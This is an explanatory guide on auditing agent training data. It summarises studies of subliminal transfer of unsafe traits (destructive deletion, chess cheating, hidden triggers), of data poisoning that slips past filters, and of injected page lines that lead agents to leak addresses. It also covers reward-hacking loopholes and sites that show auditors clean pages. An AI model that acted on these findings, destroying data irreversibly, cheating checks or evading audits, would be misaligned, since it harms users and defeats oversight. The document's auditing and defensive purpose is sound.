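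Trusted data from outside the file can help the auditor judge whether the shop invented its star ratings. Suppose an independent testing organisation rates B poorly, and such a rating is ten times as likely if the shop invented its stars as if it didn't. If the auditor initially thought there was a 5% chance that the shop had invented them, or odds of 1 to 19, the poor rating raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. The outside data is only useful if the shop couldn't influence it too.

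Knowing who controlled the page changes the auditor's estimate before they read any runs. If a separate company collected the ratings from verified buyers and the shop couldn't edit them, the dishonest world is much less likely. If the shop could edit the ratings and earned more from selling B, the auditor has good reason to look for outside evidence about the kettles.

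## Train a trial model and test its behaviour

An auditor has to train a model on the dataset and watch how it behaves to catch an influence spread as thinly as the one in the last section's sycophancy data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test in which training data that passed a safety screen still made a small research model misaligned.

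Capable models are still poor at predicting from the data alone how training will change a model, though this would take less compute than training a trial model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given fault, such as deception, clearly more common. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster rates a random case where the fault became clearly more common as riskier than a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A forecaster built for the purpose reached 0.80, and was right about 70% of the time when the fault had become clearly more common in half the cases. Its forecasts could help an auditor decide which datasets to test first, but they are wrong too often to justify leaving any dataset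 untested.

### A habit of deleting, passed on through safe tasks

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) looks for this effect in agents.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, until it chose deletion in more than 80% of new tasks of that kind. This model, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for harmless office tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words like "delete" and "wipe". They trained a fresh copy of the same model on what remained. The list of available tools in each prompt still included the destructive ones, but no plan in the training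 data used them.

The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had broken the terms of service. The agent could delete the account, but it could also suspend it or flag it for review. Dang and colleagues define a model's deletion propensity as

$$P_{\text{del}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{delete}}} \pi_\theta(a \mid t)\right],$$

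where $t$ is an ambiguous task and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{delete}}$ is the set of destructive actions. In practice they counted how often the first substantive action was destructive. They trained three students and ran each one five times on every task. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of these 1,500 trials, and the untrained model in 1.2%.

Those agents only wrote a plan. In a second test, the tools actually changed files and accounts, and the agent had up to eight turns and could look things up first without penalty. The students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

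A developer's usual tests would not have revealed a problem. The student scored 65.7% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68.4% for the untrained model, and did slightly better than the untrained model in mathematics. The students nearly always complied when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

### How much the format explains

Some of the increase comes from the student learning the teacher's brevity, which is unrelated to deletion. The teacher's plans had about 9–14 words and one tool call, while the untrained model wrote about 65 words and made three or four calls. A student that learns to take a single action immediately will sometimes take a destructive one.

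To measure this, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced each destructive tool with a reversible one. They trained students on this teacher's plans as a format-matched control. They also ran a control with a teacher trained on random harmless tasks.

| Model | Plan only: destructive action first | Tools executed: destructive action first | Tools executed: something destroyed |
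|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Once the agents could investigate before acting, the control students' first actions hardly differed from the untrained model's. Dang and colleagues treat the remaining gap of 20 points above the format-matched control as the real transfer. In the last column, the format-matched students were still about 5 points more likely than the untrained model to destroy something, so format may account for a small part of the damage too.

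The three students differed only in their random training seed, but their scores also varied widely around the 35.5% average, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. An auditor who had trained only the second student would have seen almost the same rate as in the format-matched control.

Transfer also occurred in larger models, at 33.1% against 3.8% with 14 billion parameters and 22.8% against 6.6% with 32 billion. The evidence from shell commands is weaker. On a benchmark of real shell tasks, the student's first permission change made a file fully accessible to everyone in 2 of 26 cases, which Dang and colleagues say could be noise.

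### Why reading the plans didn't help

Dang and colleagues added a language model as a second filter and told it to reject any plan that even hinted at disposing of something. In a trial set, it rejected all five destructive plans and passed all three harmless ones. On the real data, it removed 1 of 1,200 records. (The keyword filter had left only 436 plans for the three students, so 1,200 probably counts the plans before filtering.) Students trained on the remaining data averaged 41.8%, no better than the earlier 35.5%. The rejected record came from the training data of the student that had scored 8.8%. Retrained without it, that student scored 27.8%. Removing an explicit deletion command is very unlikely to have taught the student to delete, so the increase mainly shows how unstable such training is.

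A simple classifier could distinguish the deleting teacher's surviving plans from the format-matched teacher's by their wording, with an AUROC of 0.85–0.88. But the deleting teacher's plans used less consequential tools, so a student that copied the visible actions should have become more cautious. An auditor with a trusted set for comparison might notice that the data are unusual and still predict the wrong change.

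The filter itself may have carried the signal. The deleting teacher wrote destructive plans more often for some prompts than for others, so the filter removed those prompts more often. The three students' filtered data covered only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 prompts, while the control teachers' data still covered all 60. This is selection by action, as with the shop that decided which runs succeeded. If this selection carried the signal, an auditor could correctly approve every remaining record and still miss the influence, because it lies in which records are missing.

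The evidence for this is mixed. In 8 of 10 conditions, students tended to be more destructive when the filter had kept less data, but that could easily be chance. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the filter kept most of the data and the habit still transferred, so transfer doesn't require heavy filtering. A further test would be to cut the control teacher's plans down to the same surviving prompts and see whether its students become destructive.

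Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to act destructively only when a certain phrase was present. Its students didn't inherit the rule at all. But the teacher had learned the rule weakly, acting destructively in 18–64% of tasks with the phrase and 6–12% without it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether students would inherit a stronger backdoor.

### Cheating at chess, learned from lists of numbers

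*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a triggered behaviour transferred from a teacher model to its students. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on number lists from this teacher answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no names.

Their agentic experiment used a chess game in which the agent can beat the engine only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. They steered Qwen3.6-27B towards cheating by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and had the steered model continue 100,000 lists of numbers. Three fresh copies of the model, trained only on those lists, tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of 64 games each, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training. Copies trained on lists from an unsteered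 model, or from models steered in random directions, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers doesn't by itself make a model cheat.

At each position, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which is more information than a recorded trajectory usually offers, since it normally stores only the token the teacher chose. In the French experiment, a student trained on chosen tokens needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. That student peaked at 17.0% and had dropped to 8.5% by the end. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and make no claim about how often this happens in production. Yet Dang and colleagues' students also learned from chosen tokens, and they needed only a few hundred short plans.

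### Choose the right base model

A trial on whichever small model is convenient could easily miss such an influence. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether a teacher model's preference for an animal passed to a student model through number lists, comparing each student with controls. When teacher and student started from the same small Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs, typically by 35 percentage points. This happened in 18% of runs when they differed in size, typically by 2 points, and in 14% when they differed in architecture, typically by 2.5 points.

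In *Beyond Owls*, a Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers became no better at counting letters, the teacher's skill (9.5% against 9.3% for its control), although it reached 80.9% when the researchers taught it the skill directly. A possible explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the trait corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and much of that direction is specific to one model. Some traits still transfer between different models. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen student's deletion rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5% even though its teacher was a Llama model.

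The trial model should therefore start from the same base model as the student model the developer plans to deploy. Training it can still take little compute. Dang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA, and estimate that all their experiments would take about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. If the production model is too big even for that, a smaller model from the same family can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Some models may hardly be susceptible. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found essentially no transfer in Ministral and a large effect in Qwen.

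### Clean data can bring out a hidden behaviour

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that training a student on one source's runs alone can completely hide the effect of those runs. An auditor who distrusts a source and isolates its runs to see their effect undiluted might therefore miss it.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that all contained the same user name. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on only these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt contained the name. They then mixed the same 5,000 examples with 100,000 number lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on this mixture answered in German on 72.0% of prompts with the name and on none without it.

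The extra training steps don't explain the difference, because a student that trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for just as long stayed at 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced a rate of at most 4.0%. When Clarke and colleagues held the total at 30,000 lists, the rate was highest (58.7%) when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and zero when all or none were.

The effect also occurs with data other than numbers. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that asked it to care only about passing. A student trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt the rate stayed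 at 4.5%, so a safety test that used only normal prompts would have missed the effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so the student can attribute the trait to either. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, and let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the parts that the student attributes to the task and the trigger. Leaving out random noise, training minimises

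$$n_p\,(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2 .$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean tasks are to the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is to change the student's response to the task and to the trigger through training. They act like extra examples without the trait, $a$ of them with only the task and $c$ with only the trigger. The trigger is a name, which is a much weaker feature than a whole task, so changing the response to it by a given amount takes a larger change in the parameters, and $c$ is therefore much larger than $a$.

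Setting the derivatives to zero gives the share of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger, $L = b_{\text{trig}}/\theta$:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}} .$$

With $a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$ and $q = 1$, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 30} \approx 0.03, \qquad\text{and with 100,000 clean ones}\qquad L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 0.015} \approx 0.76 .$$

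The clean examples show the task without the trait, so linking the trait to the task fits the data poorly, and the student links it to the trigger instead. More poisoned examples can't do this, because the task and the trigger always appear together in them. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is still 0.03. Unrelated clean data ($q = 0$) don't help either. Consistent with this, the student produced no German when general instruction data replaced the clean number lists.

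Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, and $L$ is a share of the trait rather than a rate of German answers, so its closeness to 72% means nothing. The model also fails in some cases. For example, another student, Gemma-3-4b-it, did learn the behaviour from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data.

### Test the mixture that will be used

The test questions were ordinary conversation, so the 0% result applies to prompts unlike the training task. On tasks like those in the records, the formula predicts the opposite error. With the poisoned examples alone, $b_{\text{task}}$ is about 0.96 of $\theta$, so the student would show the trait on that task with or without the trigger.

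Suppose something about one shop leads the teacher to prefer expensive kettles there. If the auditor trains a trial student only on that shop's runs, it might prefer expensive kettles everywhere. The student the developer deploys also learns from runs at other shops, where the teacher bought sensibly, so it might connect the preference with the shop's name and show it wherever the name appears, even in a task that isn't shopping. Testing the trial student could therefore lead the auditor to overestimate the risk in ordinary shopping and underestimate the risk when the name appears.

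A smaller sample of the right mixture can mislead too. With a tenth of the data, or 500 poisoned and 10,000 clean examples, the formula gives $L \approx 0.24$ instead of 0.76. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour with 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not at all with 400. Batch size also mattered. With 500 poisoned examples, no student learned the behaviour at batch sizes of 64 or below, but some did at 128 and 256. The trial should therefore use the whole planned mixture and the production settings as far as the budget allows, and the auditor should report anything cut beside the result.

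### None of these influences came from a web page

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned their teacher to delete things. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned or steered theirs, and Clarke and colleagues used a system prompt or built the data themselves. None of them tested whether a hostile page or tool can give a teacher a trait that then reaches the student through harmless-looking runs, so the claim that this can happen is an inference.

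Clarke and colleagues' German teacher is the closest case to an agent that reads an injected line on a page. Its parameters never changed, but a passage of text in its context left a trace in lists of numbers. An injected line is also text in the teacher's context, so it might leave a similar trace in later steps of the same run. The experiment with the deleted system prompt and honest answers also suggests this. But a system prompt applies to every run, while a page affects only the runs that visit it, and there may be too few of those to change the trial model's behaviour.

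The inference is safer when the teacher carries the influence from run to run. It might keep a memory of earlier sites, or it might be a former student that learned from compromised runs and now serves as the teacher for the next collection. In the second case, it would have acquired its habit by fine-tuning, as Dang and colleagues' teacher did.

A direct experiment on subliminal transfer from a web page would collect runs of the same tasks in a hostile and a clean environment, delete every run in which the hostile content or its effects are visible, and train student models on the remaining runs from each environment. Until somebody does this, an auditor should treat such transfer as a possibility that justifies a behavioural test, but not as an established attack.

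### A test plan

Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks. The auditor should write down the tasks, the comparisons and the threshold for concern before training anything, and then compare at least these models.

| Model | Training data | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | None | How the base model already behaves |
| Trial students | The full planned mixture | How the deployed student is likely to behave |
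| Format-matched controls | The same mixture, with the suspect runs replaced by runs of the same tasks, in the same format, from an environment the developer controls | How much any data of this form would change behaviour |

The runs for the third row are the hardest to get. For a suspect shop, the developer could host a copy of the site with neutral content and record the same teacher there. If that costs too much, runs from a comparable shop with a different owner are a weaker substitute, because the tasks and pages will differ too.

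**Tasks.** A task is useful if a sensible agent could act in several ways, one of which would benefit somebody who controlled part of the environment. The agent might choose between two equally good kettles, be offered an optional warranty at checkout, or fill in a form that asks for more personal details than the order needs. The number of alternatives affects what the test can detect. When Dang and colleagues offered only one harmless alternative to deletion, the untrained model chose deletion 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%. With five alternatives, the figures were 9.2% and 49.9%, a far clearer difference. The auditor should let the agents use working tools in an isolated environment, because plans alone exaggerated the effect of format.

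The tasks should also cover behaviours close to the suspected one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on a teacher's harmless output changed a student's preferences among 30 related options. In 75% of 900 cases, the option that gained the most was not the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. If the auditor suspects that a shop pushed one brand of kettle, the test should include the shop's other products and similar brands. A test that finds no change in one behaviour also doesn't rule out changes in others. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), students trained on a teacher's summaries almost always picked up a preference for whales but never one for giraffes.

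**Features of each source.** The auditor should give the trial model two versions of every task, one with features found only in a particular source's runs and one without them. These include the site's name, the wording of a tool's replies, a badge, a page layout or a campaign code in the address. Clarke and colleagues' German-speaking student would have passed any test that left out the user name. An imperfect imitation of the source may still reveal a problem. In their grading experiment, a system prompt that only resembled the original drew misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the original. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising such features before mixing data from several sources, so that the student can't link a behaviour to one source, but they haven't tested this.

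**Seeds.** The scores of Dang and colleagues' three students had a standard deviation of 25.6 points, so their average has a standard error of about 15. If the auditor trains three trial students and three controls, and the data make no difference, all the trial students will still score above all the controls one time in 20. With five of each, this happens one time in 252. The auditor should report every student's score, because the developer will deploy one model, not an average. Extra test tasks can't replace extra students, but a very short test can also give misleading results. Dang and colleagues' first evaluation, with 20 tasks, showed larger effects than their later one with 100, and a difference between model sizes that disappeared in the later one.

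**Threshold.** Chen and colleagues counted a fault as having grown only if its rise over the untrained model was statistically significant in a question-by-question comparison and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. An auditor can apply the same rule, using the format-matched controls to measure the drift.

If the trial students fail, the auditor can replace one source at a time with comparable runs and retrain. If the behaviour disappears when one shop's runs are gone, those runs were needed to produce it in this mixture. But the teacher may already have had the habit, as in Dang and colleagues' experiment, where the environment was harmless throughout. To find out whether something on the shop's pages caused the behaviour, the auditor has to run the teacher there again.

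## Repeat the collection with the environment changed

If a trial student trained on a shop's runs learns to send customers' addresses away, the cause could be the injected line on the kettle page or the checkout form. Every recorded run contains both, so the auditor needs new runs in which only one of them changes.

To test the line, the same teacher does the same tasks in the same shop, and a coin toss before each run decides whether the page includes the line. If $E$ is 1 with the line and 0 without it, the auditor estimates

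$$\Delta = P(a \mid do(E=1)) - P(a \mid do(E=0)),$$

where $a$ is the suspicious action. The coin toss has nothing to do with the user's request, the price or the time of day, so none of these can act as a confounder.

The comparison shows what caused an action, but not whether that cause was deceptive. In the example of kettles A and B, hiding the star ratings would show that the ratings made the teacher prefer B, but not whether the shop had invented them.

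### How to run the comparison

The auditor first fixes the teacher's model version, system prompt, tools, agent software and sampling settings, but runs will still vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, collecting 60,000 trajectories. An unchanged agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. The variation remained even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero.

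Next, the auditor restores the site or tool from a snapshot before every run, so that earlier orders and reviews don't carry over. The auditor also has to return the teacher's history to the same point. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that had read faulty predictions about which compounds to test for heart risks. Replacing the prediction file afterwards corrected none of the agent's 39 changed decisions, but restoring the agent to its state before it read the file and giving it correct scores corrected all 39.

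Then the auditor changes one element. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) moved one inferior product in a simulated shop to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. After the move, the number of runs in which agents opened the product's page rose from 45 of 60 to all 60, and the number in which they bought it rose from 0 to 48. The request, the catalogue and the product details stayed the same, so the move caused the purchases.

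An auditor without a copy of the site can put a program between the agent and the live site to alter pages before the agent receives them. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used such a program in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, which covers more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. They changed prices and ratings and added notices, such as one calling a product a best seller, and they included trials without a notice for comparison. Some agents' choices shifted by over 90 percentage points, while people's shifted by 4 to 10 points on average.

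The auditor should choose which action to count before the runs start, because runs soon diverge and step-by-step comparison becomes unreliable. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the option a web agent had chosen at its first step and reran the agent. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs.

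The comparison needs new runs in both the original and the changed environment. If the teacher leaks addresses in 10% of runs whatever the page contains, an auditor who picks a recorded run because it leaked, then reruns it without the line, will usually see the leak disappear even though the line didn't cause it. Running the original environment twice also shows how much results vary by chance. In one experiment by Yi and colleagues, an agent cited different sentences in 5 of 382 comparisons between a run with altered tool values and a run with correct ones. It did so in 8 of 382 comparisons between two runs with the same correct values, so the alteration had no visible effect.

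Starting each run just before the suspected page saves time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that rebuilds the exact input behind an agent's decision, replaces an observation and runs the agent forward many times. The software found the decisive step in artificial test cases where Shah already knew which step it was. Runs that start just before the page can't show whether the element also affects how often the teacher reaches it.

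### How many runs it takes

For two action rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, the approximate number of runs needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

A test at 5% significance raises a false alarm in 5% of experiments in which the element makes no difference. If it has 80% power, it detects a real difference of the assumed size four times out of five. These choices give $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

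In the descaling-kit example, the banner was on 10% of pages and raised the overall purchase rate from 5% to 12.5%. If each run covers one page, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.1094)}{0.075^2} \approx 220$$

runs with the shop's banner campaign on and 220 with it off. Suppose the teacher buys the kit in 27 of the first 220 runs and 11 of the others. The difference is 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 12.5. If it had bought the kit 11 times in each arm, the interval would run from about −4 to +4 points. The auditor could then rule out a large effect but not a small one.

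Now suppose the banner is on only 2% of pages. It still raises the rate there from 5% to 80%, but the overall rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.5\%,$$

and detecting the rise from 5% takes about 3,800 runs per arm. Most of those runs would be wasted on pages that never had a banner. If the auditor tests only the pages that did, with and without it, the comparison is between 80% and 5%. The formula gives three runs per arm, but its approximation fails for such small numbers. An exact test reaches 80% power with eight.

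| What the auditor tests | Action rates | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, banner on 10% of them | 12.5% against 5% | 220 |
| All pages, banner on 2% of them | 6.5% against 5% | 3,800 |
| Only pages that had the banner | 80% against 5% | 8 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula squares the difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues with the same pattern, in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

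Testing affected pages directly only works if the auditor knows which pages those are, so the earlier searches and group comparisons still matter. The test measures the banner's effect only on those pages. To estimate how many actions the banner caused in the whole dataset, the auditor multiplies the average effect per page by the number of pages that had the banner.

These counts assume that the runs are independent. Ten repeats of 22 tasks provide less information than 220 different tasks, and if the teacher always acts the same way on a given task, the repeats provide no new information. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that treating repeats as independent gives unreliable significance levels. An auditor can avoid this by using each task in both arms and calculating the confidence interval from whole tasks instead of single runs.

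### A trap added to an otherwise identical task

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) uses paired environments to study AI agents that look for security flaws. In each of 11 web exercises, the agent must exploit a weakness to recover a secret string called a flag. Each exercise also has a trapped version, which adds one misleading item, such as a note pointing to a fake administrator page. The weakness, the solution and the program that checks the flag stay the same, so the researchers can attribute differences to the trap.

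The experiment included 605 trials without traps and 3,061 with one of 14 traps. Without traps, six models given a short standard prompt captured 41% of the flags. The traps that redirected the agent typically reduced GPT-OSS 120B's captures by between half and two-thirds, but hardly reduced Gemma-4 31B's. Agents that still succeeded typically needed about 20 more turns. An auditor who counted only successes would miss these extra turns, and a student model trained on those runs would learn to take the same detours.

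The individual results are weak because there were only five trials per combination and no significance tests. DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved one exercise in all five trials without a trap and in two of five with certain traps. If the trap made no difference, seven successes in ten trials would split at least that unevenly one time in six. The researchers chose which exercises to report partly by their success rates without traps, then used the same trials as the baseline, which may slightly exaggerate the drops.

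In their experiments, GPT-OSS 120B captured the flag in 28% of the trapped runs in which it followed a decoy and 65% of those in which it didn't. This difference doesn't show that following a decoy lowered the success rate, because the agent itself decided whether to follow one, and an agent that is already failing has more time to try one. Only the comparison between runs with and without the trap avoids this problem.

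Golinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a control that added harmless text of similar size. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, included such a control in a question-answering test. They gave agents a source containing the right answer, the same source with a wrong answer of similar length, or no extra source. On 135 questions, three models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one, so the answer itself affected the scores, not just the presence of another document.

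For the kettle page, the matching control would be a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place. If the teacher leaks the address only when it reads the injected line, the line's content is responsible. If it also leaks the address after reading the harmless sentence, any extra text at that spot may cause the leak.

### Taking the loophole away

Removing an element can also produce reliable labels for testing other detection methods. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on maths and programming tasks with a loophole. In one version of the maths tasks, the problem's ID number was the correct answer. In another, the checking program accepted any negative number.

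To find out whether a model had used the ID, they gave it the same problem with a wrong ID. If it then failed, they labelled the original answer as cheating. They also corrected the faulty checker and rescored the existing answers, which required no new runs. An auditor can likewise apply a corrected success check to stored runs, including rejected ones, to see which the developer should have kept.

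The labelled tests used 1,498 maths problems and 2,297 programming problems. When a 3-billion-parameter model had learned to use the leaked answers, a larger model that read its reasoning detected the cheating with an F1 of about 0.7 in maths and less than 0.1 in programming. The researchers' own method, which measures how early in its reasoning a model can already give the rewarded answer, reached nearly 1.0 in maths and 0.6 in programming. Much of the cheating came with reasoning that looked sound, so human or automated readers couldn't have supplied these labels.

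Wang and colleagues point out that the wrong-ID test is stricter than removing the ID. But it can also overcount cheating, because a wrong ID might mislead a model that could have solved the problem unaided. An auditor who replaces a shop's true rating with a false one faces the same ambiguity. Adding an arm with no rating shows how much the teacher relied on the true rating and how much the false one misled it.

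### Setting the starting state

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the features that drive an expert's actions without changing those features directly. Like de Haan and colleagues, they wanted to prevent causal confusion, but their method doesn't require querying the expert further or running policies to see what reward they get.

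They start each demonstration from a random state, such as a random position of a cart and the pole balanced on it. For each observed feature $O$, they check whether some part $S^i$ of the starting state is statistically related both to the feature and to an action soon afterwards:

$$S^i_1 \not\perp O_1 \quad\text{and}\quad S^i_1 \not\perp A_t \quad\text{for some } t \le H,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which the expert should react. If no part of the state passes both checks, the method hides the feature from the student. To measure the relationships, they use Hoeffding's $D$, a statistic that runs from −0.5 to 1 and is above zero when two quantities are related.

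In the cart experiment, a coloured square in the corner showed the expert's previous action. With $H = 3$ and a threshold of 0.001, the method hid the square and kept the two features describing the cart and pole. Over five training runs, its students clearly outperformed ordinary clones and came close to students for whom the researchers had covered the square by hand. In a second task, with a two-jointed arm, the method's students also beat ordinary clones but didn't fully match the hand-corrected students.

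A web auditor could randomise prices, stock and starting pages in the same way. But the method assumes that the expert reacts only to features that depend on the underlying state of the task, and an injected line violates that assumption. The line doesn't depend on the price or stock of the kettles, so the method would hide it as irrelevant even if it had caused every leak. The student would then learn the leaks without their cause, as with the stripped banner. To avoid this, the auditor has to randomise the line too.

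### When something is missing or different

**The site has changed or gone.** *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of sampled web tasks expired within a year. *WebFovea* (2026) used 100 tasks on live sites and reports that 16 of the sites were unreachable and that 13 tasks had reference answers that were out of date or used a different definition. Public archives are a poor substitute because an agent gets an error when it visits a page the archive didn't save, as *TimeWarp* (2026) points out. *PersonaTrail* (2026) describes replaying recorded trajectories before each round of testing to find the tasks that no longer work.

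Without a working site, the auditor can still test single steps from the stored inputs. The auditor gives the teacher everything it had seen up to the kettle page, both with and without the line, and records its next action many times. This works well for testing an immediate leak, but it can't test an influence that takes effect several pages later, because nobody knows what the site would have returned.

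**The site may treat auditors differently.** In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a classifier distinguished AI agents, ordinary crawlers and people on a test site with 100% accuracy. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) also told seven browsing agents apart by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. A site could therefore show its injected line to the collecting agent and a clean page to an auditor with a different browser. Neither study measured how many sites do this. The auditor should use the original agent software and a similar network connection, and compare the new pages with the stored ones. If they differ, a proxy can restore the stored content.

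If the provider has retired the teacher, the auditor can use a substitute model, but it may react very differently, even if it comes from the same family. When Li and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models in shops that steered customers, Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs, Terra in 11.7% and Luna in none. If the substitute obeys the suspect line, the auditor learns that the line can influence some models, but if it ignores the line, the auditor learns little about the teacher. A substitute is more credible if its action rates match the teacher's recorded rates on pages that nobody suspects.

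**The suspected element isn't the real one.** The auditor removes the line, and the teacher leaks the address just as often. The auditor can then list ten elements and, in every run, toss a separate coin for each to decide whether to include it. With 440 runs, each element is present in about 220 and absent from about 220, so one set of runs tests all ten. But at 5% significance, testing ten harmless elements gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A 0.5% threshold for each element lowers that chance to 5%, but it raises the number of runs needed in the example comparing 5% with 12.5% from 220 per arm to about 370.

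The effects of several elements may also overlap. In one of the CAVEAT shops, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product every time without steering. Sponsored placement alone reduced this to 63.3% and biased ranking alone to 75.0%, but all eight steering methods together reduced it only to 51.7%. That drop of 48.3 points is much smaller than the sum of the separate drops. If a page has two such influences, removing one may change little because the other still affects the agent. The auditor therefore needs an arm with every suspected influence removed.

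An element's effect can also depend on how the agent approaches the task. In a physics puzzle from *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), removing a deflector ruined one solution but did not affect another. Such a difference could go unnoticed if every task leads the teacher to take the same approach.

**The clean copy may still contain manipulated data.** A developer might host a copy of the shop without the injected line but fill it with the shop's own product data, including invented ratings. The teacher would then prefer kettle B in both arms, and the comparison would show no difference. That result shows only that the line didn't cause the preference, because nothing else changed. The auditor can go back to the list of who controlled what and, one party at a time, replace all of that party's content with data from a source it couldn't influence.

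### Compare independently controlled environments

When an auditor can't recreate one environment, it may help to compare several that different people controlled. Suppose the teacher accepts an optional warranty in 40% of runs at one shop and in 4–6% at four others. The developer could keep only behaviour that is stable across the shops, so that

$$P(a \mid o, e) \approx P(a \mid o, e') \quad\text{for every pair of environments } e \text{ and } e',$$

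and drop or recollect the runs in which the teacher accepted the warranty at the first shop. This needs no suspicion about a specific element, and an attacker who controls one shop can't influence the others.

The protection depends on the shops being independent. If each of five shops has a separate 10% chance of pushing warranties, the chance that at least three do is under 1%. If all five use the same checkout software, and its maker has a 10% chance of pushing warranties, the chance that all five do is 10%. If the maker did push them, the warranty rate would be the same everywhere, and the rule would keep the behaviour. A shared search tool, advertising network or simulated user creates the same weakness, as does a single owner running several shops under different names.

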